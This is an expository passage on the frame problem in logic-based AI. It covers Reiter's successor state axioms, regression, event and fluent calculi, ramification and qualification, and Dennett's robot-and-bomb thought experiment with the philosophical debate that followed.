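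Lifschitz traced this way of writing effects to the 1987 discovery that Prolog programs resemble sets of Reiter's defaults. A Prolog rule runs in one direction, from its conditions to its conclusion. Writing effects in this form let researchers use the frame default in runnable programs, and by 2001 the frame default was part of a system for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several faults. Lifschitz considered the frame default "fully exonerated". But one-way rules have limits. Adding the observation that Fred survived leaves the theory above with no extension, because its rules provide no way to conclude that something must have happened to the gun.

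In each of these repairs, the user supplies causal knowledge that Y1 to Y4 leave out. Y3 can equally be read as "a loaded gun kills" or as "if Fred survives, the gun was not loaded", and minimising ab gives no reason to prefer the first reading. Preferring late changes adds a direction in time, and a one-way rule adds a direction of inference. Minimising causes, or comparing all possible situations, takes account of a loaded gun's deadliness even if nobody fires it. Hanks and McDermott were therefore right that "assume as little change as possible" is not a complete theory of inertia, since choosing what to minimise depends on knowing what causes what. McCarthy was also right that this knowledge can go into the axioms.

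The shooting problem also led some researchers to ask whether the frame problem needed nonmonotonic logic. Effect axioms usually have a regular form, so if a user lists every action that can change a fluent, a mechanical procedure can generate the missing axioms in classical logic.

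## How was the logical frame problem solved?

Raymond Reiter, who had proposed the frame default in the 1970s, later published a solution that uses no defaults. *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (Reiter, 1991) gives a procedure that turns the effect axioms for a fluent into a single formula of classical logic. Both the changes and the non-changes follow from that formula. Reiter built the procedure from ideas by Edwin Pednault, Andrew Haas and Lenhart Schubert.

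### Explaining changes

*ADL* (Pednault 1989) described a planning language in which an action's effects can depend on the situation. The user states these effects in a regular form, specifying for each action and fluent exactly when the action makes the fluent true and exactly when it makes it false. If these conditions are complete, a program can write the frame axioms, since a true fluent stays true unless the condition for making it false holds. But the program still has to write them for every pair of action and fluent.

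Haas (1987), in *The Case for Domain-Specific Frame Axioms*, started from the change instead of the action. One of his axioms, for a robot that holds things, amounts to this:

holding(x, s) ∧ ¬holding(x, result(a, s)) → a = putdown(x)

If the robot was holding x before an action and is not holding it afterwards, the action was putting x down. So a robot holding a box still holds it after any action except putting it down. This one formula replaces separate frame axioms for walking, painting, opening doors and so on.

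Schubert (1990), in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, named such formulas explanation closure axioms, because each gives a complete list of explanations for a kind of change. He argued that people need this knowledge anyway. Someone who finds the grass wet thinks almost at once of rain, a sprinkler, dew or melted snow. He also pointed out that ordinary frame axioms become false when an agent can do two things at once. A robot that drops a box while walking is no longer holding it when the walk ends, so the axiom "walking does not affect what the robot holds" is false in that case. An explanation closure axiom that lists dropping as a way to stop holding something can remain true.

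Haas and Schubert wrote these axioms by hand. Reiter showed how to generate them from effect axioms in Pednault's form.

### Building a successor state axiom

Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, in *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, explain the procedure with objects that a robot can break or repair. In a simplified version with one robot, where fragility never changes, the effect axioms are:

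- D1. fragile(x) → broken(x, result(drop(x), s))
- D2. ¬broken(x, result(repair(x), s))

The first step is to replace the named actions with a variable a and move the names into the conditions:

- D3. a = drop(x) ∧ fragile(x) → broken(x, result(a, s))
- D4. a = repair(x) → ¬broken(x, result(a, s))

These mean the same as D1 and D2. If there were other ways to break things, the user would join them to the left side of D3 with "or".

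The user then assumes that the list is complete, so that nothing else breaks or repairs an object. This gives two explanation closure axioms:

- D5. ¬broken(x, s) ∧ broken(x, result(a, s)) → a = drop(x) ∧ fragile(x)
- D6. broken(x, s) ∧ ¬broken(x, result(a, s)) → a = repair(x)

Suppose a vase is broken after some action. If it was not broken before, D5 implies that the robot dropped it and that it is fragile. If it was already broken, D4 implies that the action was not repairing it. Conversely, dropping a fragile vase breaks it by D3, and a broken vase that the robot does not repair stays broken by D6. Together, these facts give the successor state axiom for "broken":

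- D7. broken(x, result(a, s)) ↔ (a = drop(x) ∧ fragile(x)) ∨ (broken(x, s) ∧ a ≠ repair(x))

For any fluent F, let γ⁺(a, s) be the condition under which action a makes F true in situation s, and γ⁻(a, s) the condition under which it makes F false. The general form is

F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

So F holds after an action exactly when the action makes it true, or when it held before and the action does not make it false. Reiter's axiom has the same form as McCarthy's 1985 axiom for STRIPS, which describes which propositions are in a database. Because Reiter's axiom describes the world instead, a user can leave facts about the starting situation open, or state only that one of two things is true.

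The procedure also requires that γ⁺ and γ⁻ are never both true for the same objects, action and situation. Otherwise the effect axioms would imply that the fluent is both true and false afterwards. In the example, this could happen only if dropping a vase and repairing it were the same action. Classical logic allows two names to stand for one thing, so the user has to exclude this with unique names axioms:

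- drop(x) ≠ repair(y)
- drop(x) = drop(y) → x = y

Inertia also depends on such axioms. To prove that a broken vase stays broken when the robot paints it, the program needs an axiom that painting the vase and repairing it are different actions.

Reiter's axioms are still subject to the limits of classical logic. D7 implies that an unbroken vase survives an explosion. If the user learns that a bomb breaks whatever is next to it, adding that fact to D7 produces a contradiction when a bomb goes off beside an unbroken vase. The user instead has to add the new effect axiom to D1 and D2 and run the procedure again, which puts a third alternative into D7. The user still makes an assumption that can fail, but makes it before the program starts to reason. McCarthy wanted a program that could take such a fact as advice. A program that uses Reiter's axioms can do this only if it keeps the original effect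 axioms and can rebuild D7 from them.

### How much there is to write

In *A Situation Calculus Approach to Modeling and Programming Agents*, Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter estimate that a user needs about two frame axioms for every pair of action and fluent, one for when the fluent stays true and one for when it stays false. Reiter's method needs one successor state axiom for each fluent and, for each action, one axiom that states when the action is possible. The household robot with 20 actions and 50 fluents would need up to 2,000 frame axioms, but only 70 axioms with Reiter's method. With 200 actions and 500 fluents, the numbers are 200,000 and 700.

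Soutchanski's lecture *Introduction to Situation Calculus* (2025), which uses some of Reiter's slides, counts Reiter's axioms in the same way but leaves out the unique names axioms. The number of unique names axioms grows with the square of the number of actions. For 20 actions there are 190 pairs of names to distinguish, more than all the other axioms together. But these axioms follow a fixed pattern, so nobody has to think about them, and a program can compare the names instead.

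The number of axioms is also a rather weak measure, since anyone can join a hundred axioms into one with "and". Their total length matters more. Schubert argued that adding explanation closure is roughly a matter of changing "if" to "if and only if", so the result should be about as long as the effect axioms. He described this as an intuitive and empirical argument about the theories people naturally write, and did not claim a proof. *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) points out that a successor state axiom can become very long if thousands or millions of actions influence the fluent. But there would be just as many effect axioms for that fluent, and the user would have had to write those anyway.

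### The shooting problem again

For the story of Fred and the gun, the successor state axioms are:

- G1. loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ loaded(s)
- G2. alive(result(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

No action in the story unloads the gun or revives Fred, so G1 has no condition for unloading and G2 has none for revival. By G1, the gun is loaded after the loading and still loaded after the wait. By G2, Fred is not alive after the shot. G1 is false in the rival model, where the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. The user has already stated that waiting does not unload guns, so the program does not have to compare models or select which changes to minimise.

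Schubert gave another example of an error caused by minimising change. A robot drops an object that may or may not be fragile. A program that minimises abnormality infers that the object did not break, and therefore that it was not fragile. D7 correctly implies only that the object breaks if it is fragile.

### Regression

Reiter's axioms also let the program answer questions about later situations by a method called regression. The program takes a fluent in the situation after the last action and replaces it with the right side of its successor state axiom, which mentions only the situation before that action. It repeats this until the only situation left is S0.

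*Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) illustrates this with a switch that someone toggles twice. The axiom for the switch is

up(result(a, s)) ↔ (a = toggle ∧ ¬up(s)) ∨ (up(s) ∧ a ≠ toggle)

When a is toggle, the right side reduces to ¬up(s). The switch is therefore up after the second toggle exactly when it is not up after the first. Another replacement turns this condition into ¬¬up(S0), so the switch is up at the end exactly when it was up at the start.

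Regression also solves the murder mystery, in which someone shoots at Fred and then waits, and Fred is dead at the end. By G2, Fred is alive after the wait if and only if he is alive after the shot, and he is alive after the shot if and only if, in S0, he was alive and the gun was not loaded. Since he was alive in S0 but is dead at the end, the gun must have been loaded. The program finds this explanation by reasoning backwards with the same axioms it uses to predict.

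Soutchanski uses regression to check whether a series of transactions in a university's records is possible. In the series, Bill registers for a course and then drops it twice. A student can drop a course only if he is enrolled in it. Regression reduces this condition to "true" for the first drop and "false" for the second, so the series is impossible.

Reiter and Fiora Pirri later proved that regression gives the right answers, meaning that a question follows from all the axioms if and only if the regressed question follows from the facts about S0 and the unique names axioms. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) notes that the program can then use a standard first-order theorem prover. The prover doesn't have to search among frame axioms, which Green's 1969 program had to do.

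The method requires a different notion of a situation from McCarthy and Hayes's. In an online panel after the 1997 NRAC workshop, Reiter wrote, "A situation is a finite sequence of actions. Period." On this view, toggling the switch twice leads to a new situation even though everything is as it was before, because the history is different. The program can find the actions it has to undo in the situation's name.

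Regression can still require a lot of computation. A successor state axiom may mention several fluents, and the program must replace each one at the next step. If every replacement turns one fluent into two, a single fluent becomes 1,024 after ten actions. *Logic, Probability and Action* (2020) reports that regressed formulas can grow exponentially with the number of actions, and describes an alternative that Fangzhen Lin and Reiter called progression. In progression, the program updates its description of the world after each action and discards the old one, which may suit a robot that works for months.

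### Events on a time line

Other formalisms needed their own treatment of inertia. Hayes suggested at the NRAC panel that the frame problem was an artifact of the situation calculus. Shanahan replied that it seems to arise in any logical formalism that describes the effects of actions, including the event calculus.

Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot, at Imperial College London, introduced the event calculus in 1986. It has no result function. Events happen at times on a single line, and a fluent holds from an event that initiates it until an event that terminates it. The central rule, in a simplified form of Shanahan's later version, is

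happens(a, t1) ∧ initiates(a, f, t1) ∧ t1 < t2 ∧ ¬clipped(t1, f, t2) → holds-at(f, t2)

where clipped(t1, f, t2) means that some event between t1 and t2 terminates f. If someone loads a gun at noon, it is loaded at one o'clock unless something unloaded it in between. The rule covers the whole hour in one step, however many other events took place.

Kowalski and Sergot wrote their version as a logic program, which treats f as unclipped if it finds no event that terminates f. Shanahan instead used circumscription, applied separately to different parts of the theory. He first assumed that the only events were those the story requires, and that events have only the effects the user has described. He then combined the results with the rule above. The rule that connects the gun's state at different times is left out of the minimising, so the minimising cannot keep Fred alive by introducing a reason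 for the gun to become unloaded.

A timeline is convenient for stories in which events have dates or overlap. The situation calculus is better for comparing courses of action, because each situation branches into many possible futures. Reiter added that a planner in the situation calculus proves that a plan exists, whereas a planner in the event calculus searches for events that would explain how the goal came about.

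### Updating states

Regression and progression divide the work differently, but with successor state axioms a program still has to pass each fluent it needs through every action. Michael Thielscher designed the fluent calculus to avoid this as well. It represents everything that holds in a situation as one term, state(s), and describes an action by what it removes from the state and what it adds. For moving block x from y to z, the axiom amounts to this:

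state(result(move(x, y, z), s)) = state(s) − on(x, y) − clear(z) + on(x, z) + clear(y)

The four changes are the same as those on the STRIPS operator's delete and add lists, but here they are part of a logical equation, in which a variable can stand for whatever is unknown about the state. If the starting state consists of on(A, B), clear(A), clear(D) and an unknown remainder r, the program carries r over to the new state without examining it. For deterministic actions with finitely many effects, a mechanical procedure can produce these equations from ordinary effect axioms, and the resulting theory is essentially equivalent to one with successor state axioms.

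Action languages keep logical formulas away from the user altogether. In the language that Michael Gelfond and Lifschitz published in 1993, the shooting story consists of statements such as

- load causes Loaded
- shoot causes ¬Alive if Loaded
- initially Alive

Inertia is part of the definition of an action language. The state after an action contains the effects that the statements specify, and every other fluent keeps its value. A participant in ETAI's colloquium thought that action languages and the situation calculus have basically the same picture of the world. He thought the more important difference was that action languages separate the language for describing actions from the language for asking questions about them.

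Answer set programming is a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for sets of conclusions that are consistent with a program's rules. Its users can write the law of inertia in one line:

holds(F, T+1) :- holds(F, T), not -holds(F, T+1).

The sign ":-" means "if", the minus sign means "it is false that", and "not" means that the program cannot derive the expression that follows. So a fluent that holds at one step holds at the next, unless the program can derive that it does not. This is Reiter's frame default in a form that a computer can run. A second line likewise keeps false fluents false. To find a plan, the user lets the solver choose an action for each step and adds a rule that excludes every result that does not reach the goal.

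### The frame rule for programs

People who prove that computer programs are correct also have a frame problem. They write {P} C {Q} to mean that if P is true before the program runs command C, then Q is true afterwards. Suppose the memory cells at addresses x and y both contain 3, and the program writes 7 into the cell at x. We can't conclude that the cell at y still contains 3, because x and y may be the same address, in which case it now contains 7.

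Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, deals with this by means of a new kind of "and". P * R means that the memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. The frame rule allows this inference:

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P * R} C {Q * R}

as long as C does not assign a new value to any variable in R. If the cells at x and y are separate, R can be the fact that y's cell contains 3, and it is still true after the program changes x's cell. The rule is sound because {P} C {Q} has a stricter meaning in this logic. It also guarantees that C uses no existing memory except the part that P describes.

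A programmer can thus describe a procedure by the memory it uses, and every fact about the rest of memory carries over. Infer, a tool that Facebook released in 2015 for finding errors in programs, relies on this to analyse procedures one at a time. Inertia is easier to justify for programs than for a robot's room, because the definition of the programming language specifies which cells a command can change, while the robot's designer has to find out what happens to the cup when the robot pushes the box.

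### "More-or-less solved"

Shanahan writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the frame problem in its technical form is "more-or-less solved". He thinks that several solutions are adequate for logic-based AI and that the problem is no longer a serious obstacle there. He cites his own book among the evidence, but a range of methods now produce the expected conclusions, which supports his view. His claim applies to the task of stating concisely what actions leave unchanged, for a user who already knows what those actions change, and not to the philosophers' wider question about relevance.

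Shanahan also held that a full solution must work when actions happen at the same time, have uncertain or indirect effects, or change things continuously. Reiter's original method handles none of these cases, which is why he called it a simple solution "(sometimes)" in his chapter's subtitle. Later researchers extended it. Bacchus and colleagues, for example, considered a robot that tries to move a certain distance but may move slightly more or less. They treated each attempt as one of many exact actions, advance(x, y), where x is the distance the robot intends to move and y is the distance it actually moves. Each exact action has a definite result, so an ordinary successor state axiom can describe the robot's position, even though the robot doesn't know which of the actions it has carried out.

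At the NRAC panel, Reiter described his group's work as finding out what they could do with a solution, even an incomplete one. One product was Golog, a programming language in which a user can leave some choices open and the interpreter uses successor state axioms to find actions that work. Lespérance and colleagues used it to design software agents that arrange meetings, and Bacchus and colleagues mention a mail delivery program written in Golog that ran on two kinds of robot.

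More recently, researchers have extended regression to other questions. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) adapts it to find which action in a history caused an outcome when actions can have more than one result. In a 2025 lecture, Soutchanski named planning without a complete list of objects as a next step. *Planning with Dynamically Changing Domains* (2025) describes a planner for problems of this kind, in which actions can create or destroy objects. One example comes from the television show *Countdown*, where players combine six given numbers to reach a target. Each calculation uses up two numbers and creates a new one, so nobody can list all the objects before planning starts.

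## What do the solutions leave hard?

Reiter's procedure turns a complete list of effects into successor state axioms, but the user has to write the list. This is hard because many effects depend less on the action than on how things in the world are connected. In an example from Thielscher's *Ramification and Causality* (1997), a person flips a switch in a circuit and a lamp goes out. Someone then runs into a chair in the dark, the chair falls into a television set, and the set implodes and triggers the fire alarm. Nobody would mention the alarm when describing the effects of flipping a switch. The ramification problem is the difficulty of accounting for such indirect effects.

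The obvious remedy is to describe each action by its direct effect, state separately how things are connected, and let the program derive the indirect effects. Success depends on how the user states the connections.

### A suitcase with two latches

The usual test case is a suitcase from Lin's *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (1995). It has two latches, and a spring throws it open when both are up:

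up(Latch1, s) ∧ up(Latch2, s) → open(s)

Formulas like this, which are true in every possible situation, are called state constraints. Suppose Latch1 is up, Latch2 is down, and someone lifts Latch2. The constraint permits two outcomes that involve only one further change:

| | Latch1 | Latch2 | Suitcase | Further change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | up | down | closed | |
| Expected outcome | up | up | open | the suitcase opens |
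| Rival outcome | down | up | closed | Latch1 drops |

Neither outcome involves less change than the other, so a program that minimises change cannot choose between them. The unintended outcome arises because the constraint also implies that if Latch2 is up and the suitcase is closed, Latch1 is down. Thielscher called this kind of information evidential. Someone who sees a closed suitcase with Latch2 up can conclude that Latch1 is down, but this is no reason to expect that lifting one latch will push down the other.

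Successor state axioms also face this difficulty. If the user lists only the direct effects of lifting a latch, Reiter's procedure finds no action that opens the suitcase, so the suitcase stays closed and the axioms contradict the constraint. The user could add that lifting either latch opens the suitcase if the other is up. Thielscher objected to working out all indirect effects this way. If one switch belongs to n circuits, each with a bulb and a second switch of its own, a user who writes a separate law for every combination needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws for that switch, or 2,048 for ten circuits. Conditional effects like Pednault's would reduce this to a few laws per bulb. But Thielscher also pointed out that a single new constraint may force the user to rewrite all the laws, and conditional effects do not prevent that.

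Another approach was to divide the fluents into two classes, primary and derived. If latches are primary and "open" is derived, a program can prefer outcomes in which only derived fluents change indirectly. This works for the suitcase, but Thielscher argued that some fluents fit neither class. For example, if a spring connects two switches so that closing either one opens the other, each switch is sometimes the cause and sometimes the effect.

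### Rules that run from cause to effect

Lin's solution was to add a predicate Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes fluent p to have the truth value v in situation s. He replaced the constraint with

up(Latch1, s) ∧ up(Latch2, s) → Caused(Open, True, s)

Whatever is caused to be true is true. The program treats nothing as caused except what the rules require, and only then applies inertia. No rule causes Latch1 to drop, so it stays up. Both latches are then up, which causes the suitcase to open.

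Norman McCain and Hudson Turner, at the University of Texas at Austin, reached the same result with one-way rules of inference. McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, required an indirect effect to be caused by the action and not merely implied by it. Let S be the state before the action, E the direct effects and C the causal rules. A state S′ can come next if

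S′ = everything derivable from (S ∩ S′) ∪ E using C

where S ∩ S′ contains the facts that are the same before and after. As with Reiter's extensions, one guesses the answer and then checks it. For the suitcase, C contains the rule that if both latches are up, the suitcase is open. In the expected outcome, the only unchanged fact is that Latch1 is up. Adding the direct effect, that Latch2 is up, makes the rule apply, so the suitcase is open and the guess is confirmed. In the rival outcome, the unchanged fact is that the suitcase is closed. From this and the direct effect, no rule leads to "Latch1 is down", so the guess fails. An ordinary constraint would have allowed the inference because it can also be used backwards.

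Thielscher instead had the program apply inertia first and then repair the result. His rules have the form "up(Latch2) causes open if up(Latch1)". After the direct effects, the program applies such rules one at a time until the state satisfies all the constraints, so it can follow a long chain like the one from the switch to the fire alarm. It also records which effects have occurred so far. With the two connected switches, closing either one initially produces a state in which both are closed, and the program needs the record to determine which should now open. Thielscher gave a procedure that generates the rules from ordinary constraints, but the user has to specify which fluents can influence which others.

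*Causal Laws and Multi-Valued Fluents* (2023) traces this line of work to the distinction between being true and being caused. Peter Grünwald objected in an online discussion that it is unclear what has to happen in the world for a fluent to be "caused" in Lin's sense. Under Lin's rule, the latches keep causing the suitcase to be open as long as they are both up, whereas Thielscher's rule applies when a latch goes up. Lin's reading makes it hard to describe someone shutting the suitcase while both latches are up. *Reasoning about Action* (2011) reports McCain and Turner's answer, that nobody can do this without also moving a latch, and then raises the question of how to represent a person who simply holds the lid down.

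Causal rules have nevertheless become a standard tool. The survey *Answer Set Planning* (2022) describes a version of the suitcase example with two causal rules, one for when the suitcase is locked and one for when it is not.

### Obstacles, known and unknown

Some constraints prevent actions instead of producing indirect effects. McCain and Turner took an example from Lin and Reiter, in which an emperor has decreed that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. If the second block is yellow and the user states the decree as an ordinary constraint, painting the first block yellow changes the colour of the second. The correct conclusion is that nobody can paint the first block yellow while the decree is in force. "At most one block is yellow" has the same logical form as "at most one switch is closed", so the form doesn't show whether a constraint produces an indirect effect or rules out the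 action. McCain and Turner gave the two kinds of constraint different rules, and the user has to choose which kind each constraint is.

A program can derive an obstacle of this kind only from facts that the user has stated, and nobody can state them all. This is the qualification problem, which McCarthy and Hayes had encountered in their telephone call example. McCarthy illustrated it with a rowboat in his 1980 paper on circumscription. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other before the boat can be used to cross. McCarthy has the program assume by default that nothing prevents the crossing, so it can still make a plan.

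Defaults help a program plan, but they don't supply the knowledge it needs to explain a failure afterwards. A program can plan a car trip without checking the tailpipe because it assumes by default that nothing will prevent the car from starting. Suppose the car then fails to start because someone has pushed a potato into the tailpipe. The program can infer that something prevented the car from starting, but it can suggest a potato only if it has the fact that a blocked tailpipe stops an engine.

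Minimising obstacles can go wrong in the same way as minimising change. Suppose the program has the fact that a potato in the tailpipe keeps the engine from starting, and is told that someone pushed a potato towards the tailpipe and then turned the key. Pushing the potato normally gets it in, and turning the key normally starts the engine. Either the potato went in and kept the engine from starting, or something unknown kept the potato out and the engine started. Each possibility involves one obstacle, but people choose the first because the potato explains why the engine did not start, while nothing explains why the potato would not go in. So the program needs causal knowledge about obstacles. Some later researchers separate obstacles that follow from a theory's own causal rules from those that come from outside it, and assume by default only that the outside ones are absent.

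A program should also be able to continue after a failure. One aim of McCarthy and Lifschitz's *Proposal for Research in the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1989) was to write plans in a form that a program could easily modify when it met an unexpected obstacle.

### Actions at once, chance and falling objects

The situation calculus also assumes that exactly one event happens at a time. McCarthy and Lifschitz considered this an important limitation and wanted to remove it. In work with Michael Gelfond and Arkady Rabinov, Lifschitz treated doing a1 and a2 together as a single action, so that result(a1 + a2, s) is the situation that follows. By default, the joint action has the effects of both its parts, and the user adds exceptions. For example, lifting one side of a full bowl of soup spills the soup, but lifting both sides together does not. Indirect effects can also depend on simultaneous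 events. As *Extending Classical Logic with Inductive Definitions* points out, lifting the second latch opens the suitcase only if nobody closes the first at the same time.

Chance outcomes conflict with inertia more directly. Thielscher mentioned a gun that may or may not be loaded after someone spins its cylinder. If the gun was loaded before, staying loaded involves less change, so a program that minimises change would wrongly rule out the gun becoming unloaded. The user has to state that both outcomes are possible. Lin (1996), in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indeterminate Effects of Actions*, added that whether an action has definite effects depends on how finely one describes it.

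Other things change even when nobody does anything. If someone drops a ball from a height of 20 metres, it is about 15 metres up a second later, but inertia for its height implies that it is still at 20. One remedy is to apply inertia to the fluent that says the ball is falling. The ball then keeps falling until something stops it, and its height t seconds after release is h − ½gt², where h is the starting height and g the acceleration due to gravity. Similarly, McCarthy and Lifschitz mentioned a pool that fills with water while a valve is open. Inertia keeps the valve open as the water level rises. In such cases, the user must know which fluents stay constant and supply the law for the others.

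### What the agent knows afterwards

Actions also change what an agent knows, and in 1993 Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque extended Reiter's solution to cover this. They used a relation K(s′, s), which means that when the agent is in situation s, it might be in s′ for all it knows. The agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every such s′. The relation has a successor state axiom of its own. For an action sense that reveals whether fluent f is true, it amounts to this:

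K(s″, result(a, s)) ↔ ∃s′ (K(s′, s) ∧ s″ = result(a, s′) ∧ (a = sense → (f(s′) ↔ f(s))))

Suppose a robot does not know whether a door is open. It considers two situations possible, one with the door open and one with it closed. If it paints a wall, both possibilities remain. If it looks at the door, it keeps only the one that matches the door's actual state. If it shuts the door, the door is closed in both resulting situations, so the robot knows it is closed without looking.

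Knowledge therefore has its own form of inertia. In McCarthy and Hayes's 1969 telephone example, the repaired axioms did not imply that Ann still remembers Bob's number after looking up Carol's. Here that conclusion follows, as long as Bob's number stays the same.

Every situation the robot considers possible obeys the same effect axioms, so the robot always knows what its actions do. The account does not cover a robot that can see a closed door and a button but does not know that the button opens the door. That robot has to learn an effect, which axioms about inertia do not provide.

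### Adding a fact later

McCarthy wanted to let users supply these facts as they discovered them. *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts* (1988) observes that textbooks advise scientists to decide which phenomena to include before they build a model. But a common-sense database has to accept phenomena that nobody had in mind when it was built. Adding a formula is the simplest kind of elaboration, and giving a predicate a new argument is a larger change.

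McCarthy devised 19 variations on the missionaries and cannibals problem as tests. Amarel's three numbers can easily represent four missionaries instead of three, but they cannot represent a rule about who has the oars. *Elaboration Tolerance Through Object-Orientation* (2004) addressed all 19 variations in a logic whose descriptions are organised like object-oriented programs.

Reiter's axioms do poorly on this kind of test. If no action closes the suitcase, the successor state axiom for "open" is:

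open(result(a, s)) ↔ (a = lift(Latch1) ∧ up(Latch2, s)) ∨ (a = lift(Latch2) ∧ up(Latch1, s)) ∨ open(s)

Suppose the user discovers that a cord connects Latch1 to a drawer, so that pulling out the drawer lifts the latch. Adding this as a new premise contradicts the axiom for "up", just as adding the bomb contradicted the axiom for broken vases. The axiom for "open" must change too, since pulling out the drawer can now open the suitcase. With Lin's rules, the user adds only that pulling out the drawer causes Latch1 to be up, and the existing rule about the two latches implies that this can open the suitcase. A program can often rebuild the successor state axioms from such rules, as it can from effect axioms.

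New facts can also make a causal rule false. If someone glues the lid shut, two raised latches no longer cause the suitcase to open. The user can add this fact without rewriting the rule only if the rule already has an exception for anything that might prevent the suitcase from opening. This is why McCarthy held that elaboration tolerance requires nonmonotonic reasoning.

The solutions let the user describe the effects of actions more briefly, but the user must still know what those effects are. Overlooking an effect also does more harm than before. If a user of the 1969 axioms wrote nothing about the cup on the box, the program could not prove where the cup was after the box was pushed. A program that assumes inertia wrongly concludes that the cup stayed behind.

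## What did philosophers take the frame problem to be?

In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked how "a cognitive creature" with many beliefs about the world can update them when it acts, so that they remain "roughly faithful to the world". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as the first significant mention of the frame problem in philosophy. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of psychology, asked nearly the same question in 1983, when he wondered how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to reconsider once the robot has begun to act. Neither question is specifically about logic or about non-effects. If a robot pushes a box and still believes that the cup on it is in the old place, its beliefs are no longer faithful to the world, whether it stores them as axioms, as a list or in some other form.

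### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) explained the difficulty with a story. A robot called R1 needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a locked room with a time bomb. R1 works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring out the battery, and acts at once. But the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had stored this fact but never inferred that the bomb would come out with the battery. Dennett traced the mistake to the assumption that an action changes only what its definition lists, an assumption Fikes and Nilsson had built into STRIPS.

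The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before carrying it out. R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes while R1D1 is proving that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. R1D1 has all the facts it needs and makes no error in reasoning, but it runs out of time because an action has an enormous number of consequences and hardly any of them matter.

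The next model, R2D1, labels consequences as relevant or irrelevant so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. It sits outside the room and does nothing. When the designers shout at it, it replies that it is ignoring thousands of consequences, adding each to a list as soon as it finds that consequence irrelevant. Then the bomb goes off. The labels save R2D1 no work because it has to derive and examine each consequence before it can label it.

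Dennett concluded that a robot needs to ignore most of what it knows without first going through it. Adding axioms about relevance to classical logic cannot achieve this. He quoted Minsky's complaint that a program with such axioms would still derive all the unwanted theorems, along with statements that they are irrelevant. The designers also cannot label facts as relevant or irrelevant in advance, because relevance depends on the circumstances. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, varied the story to show this. If the battery were on the floor, a robot could pick it up without considering what was on the wagon. If it were cold enough outside the room to freeze the bomb, R1's plan would have been safe, and the temperature, which nobody had thought about, would matter.

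Better knowledge would not help R1D1 either. Dennett imagined that it knew the exact probability of every effect of its actions, from the noise of the wheels to the bomb staying on the wagon. It would still have to find the fact about the bomb among all the others, so Dennett denied that the frame problem is the problem of induction in disguise.

People seem to manage this all the time. Dennett's example was making himself a turkey sandwich at midnight and pouring a beer. To do so, he must in some sense know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, and that the turkey will travel with the plate. If someone had told him the beer was explosive or the turkey poisoned, he would have acted differently. His plan therefore depends on a great deal of information, but he consciously considers almost none of it. Introspection does not help him explain how he does it. Dennett compared philosophers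 who stop here to people who explain a magician's trick by saying the magician only appears to saw the lady in half.

Dennett did not think people plan especially well. They overlook obvious obstacles when they move a piano. He suspected they avoid painting themselves into corners mainly by remembering stories about fools who did and by checking their progress as they go. But they still have to recall the right story at the right moment.

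Some programs of the time started from a stereotype of the situation, as in Minsky's frames, and assumed that its normal features were present. Dennett regarded this as an attempt to solve in advance the frame problems a program was likely to meet. Such programs did well as long as events matched their stereotypes, but when events did not, they continued regardless, like insects, and a designer had to add a provision for each new failure.

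Dennett was not much happier with nonmonotonic logic. The "cognitive wheels" of his title are designs that may work well but, like the wheel, resemble nothing in living things. He suspected that all the proposals of the time, including circumscription, were cognitive wheels and so revealed little about how people jump to conclusions. But he allowed McCarthy the defence that a formal theory of common sense might clarify what any mechanism for it has to achieve, in a brain or a computer, even if people do not use the theory.

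### Did the philosophers change the subject?

Some researchers who had worked on the original problem thought the philosophers were discussing something else. Hayes wrote in a 1987 essay, quoted by Gryz, that Fodor "doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". According to Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998), Hayes and Drew McDermott both protested that the philosophers' further issues had no connection with the original problem.

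In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels*, McCarthy (1985) agreed with most of an earlier version of Dennett's essay. But he wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem and find a more descriptive one for the generalisation. He liked McDermott's suggestion, "the prediction problem". He also agreed with McDermott that formalising nonmonotonic reasoning had essentially solved the narrow problem. Within a year he was reading Hanks and McDermott's report on the Yale shooting problem, which challenged that view.

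McCarthy's main criticism was of another of Dennett's images, a walking encyclopedia that walks over a cliff despite knowing about cliffs. McCarthy objected that an encyclopedia containing only knowledge would not even walk. A robot also needs a mechanism for reasoning from what it knows to what it should do, and he admitted that nobody yet had a general one. Existing programs worked only because their builders had tested and corrected a particular collection of facts.

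Dennett had already apologised for taking over the name. He borrowed Hayes's phrase for the broader problem, "the whole pudding", and argued that all of it should be called the frame problem. If each solution to the narrow problem only moves a deeper difficulty to another part of the broad one, he reasoned, the name should go to the difficulty that remains unsolved.

As a complaint about terminology, the protest seems fair. A formalism that states non-effects concisely has done its job even if it does not stop a robot from thinking about wheels. But the philosophers' questions remain whatever one calls them, and Lormand thinks that anyone who wants to understand human thought as computation has to answer them. Much of the quarrel came from running three questions together. They are easier to tell apart in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a robot that takes a teacup out of a cupboard:

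- **Representing non-effects.** How can the designer state that taking the cup changes neither the colour of the teapot nor the temperature of the room, without writing an axiom for each? This is the logical frame problem.
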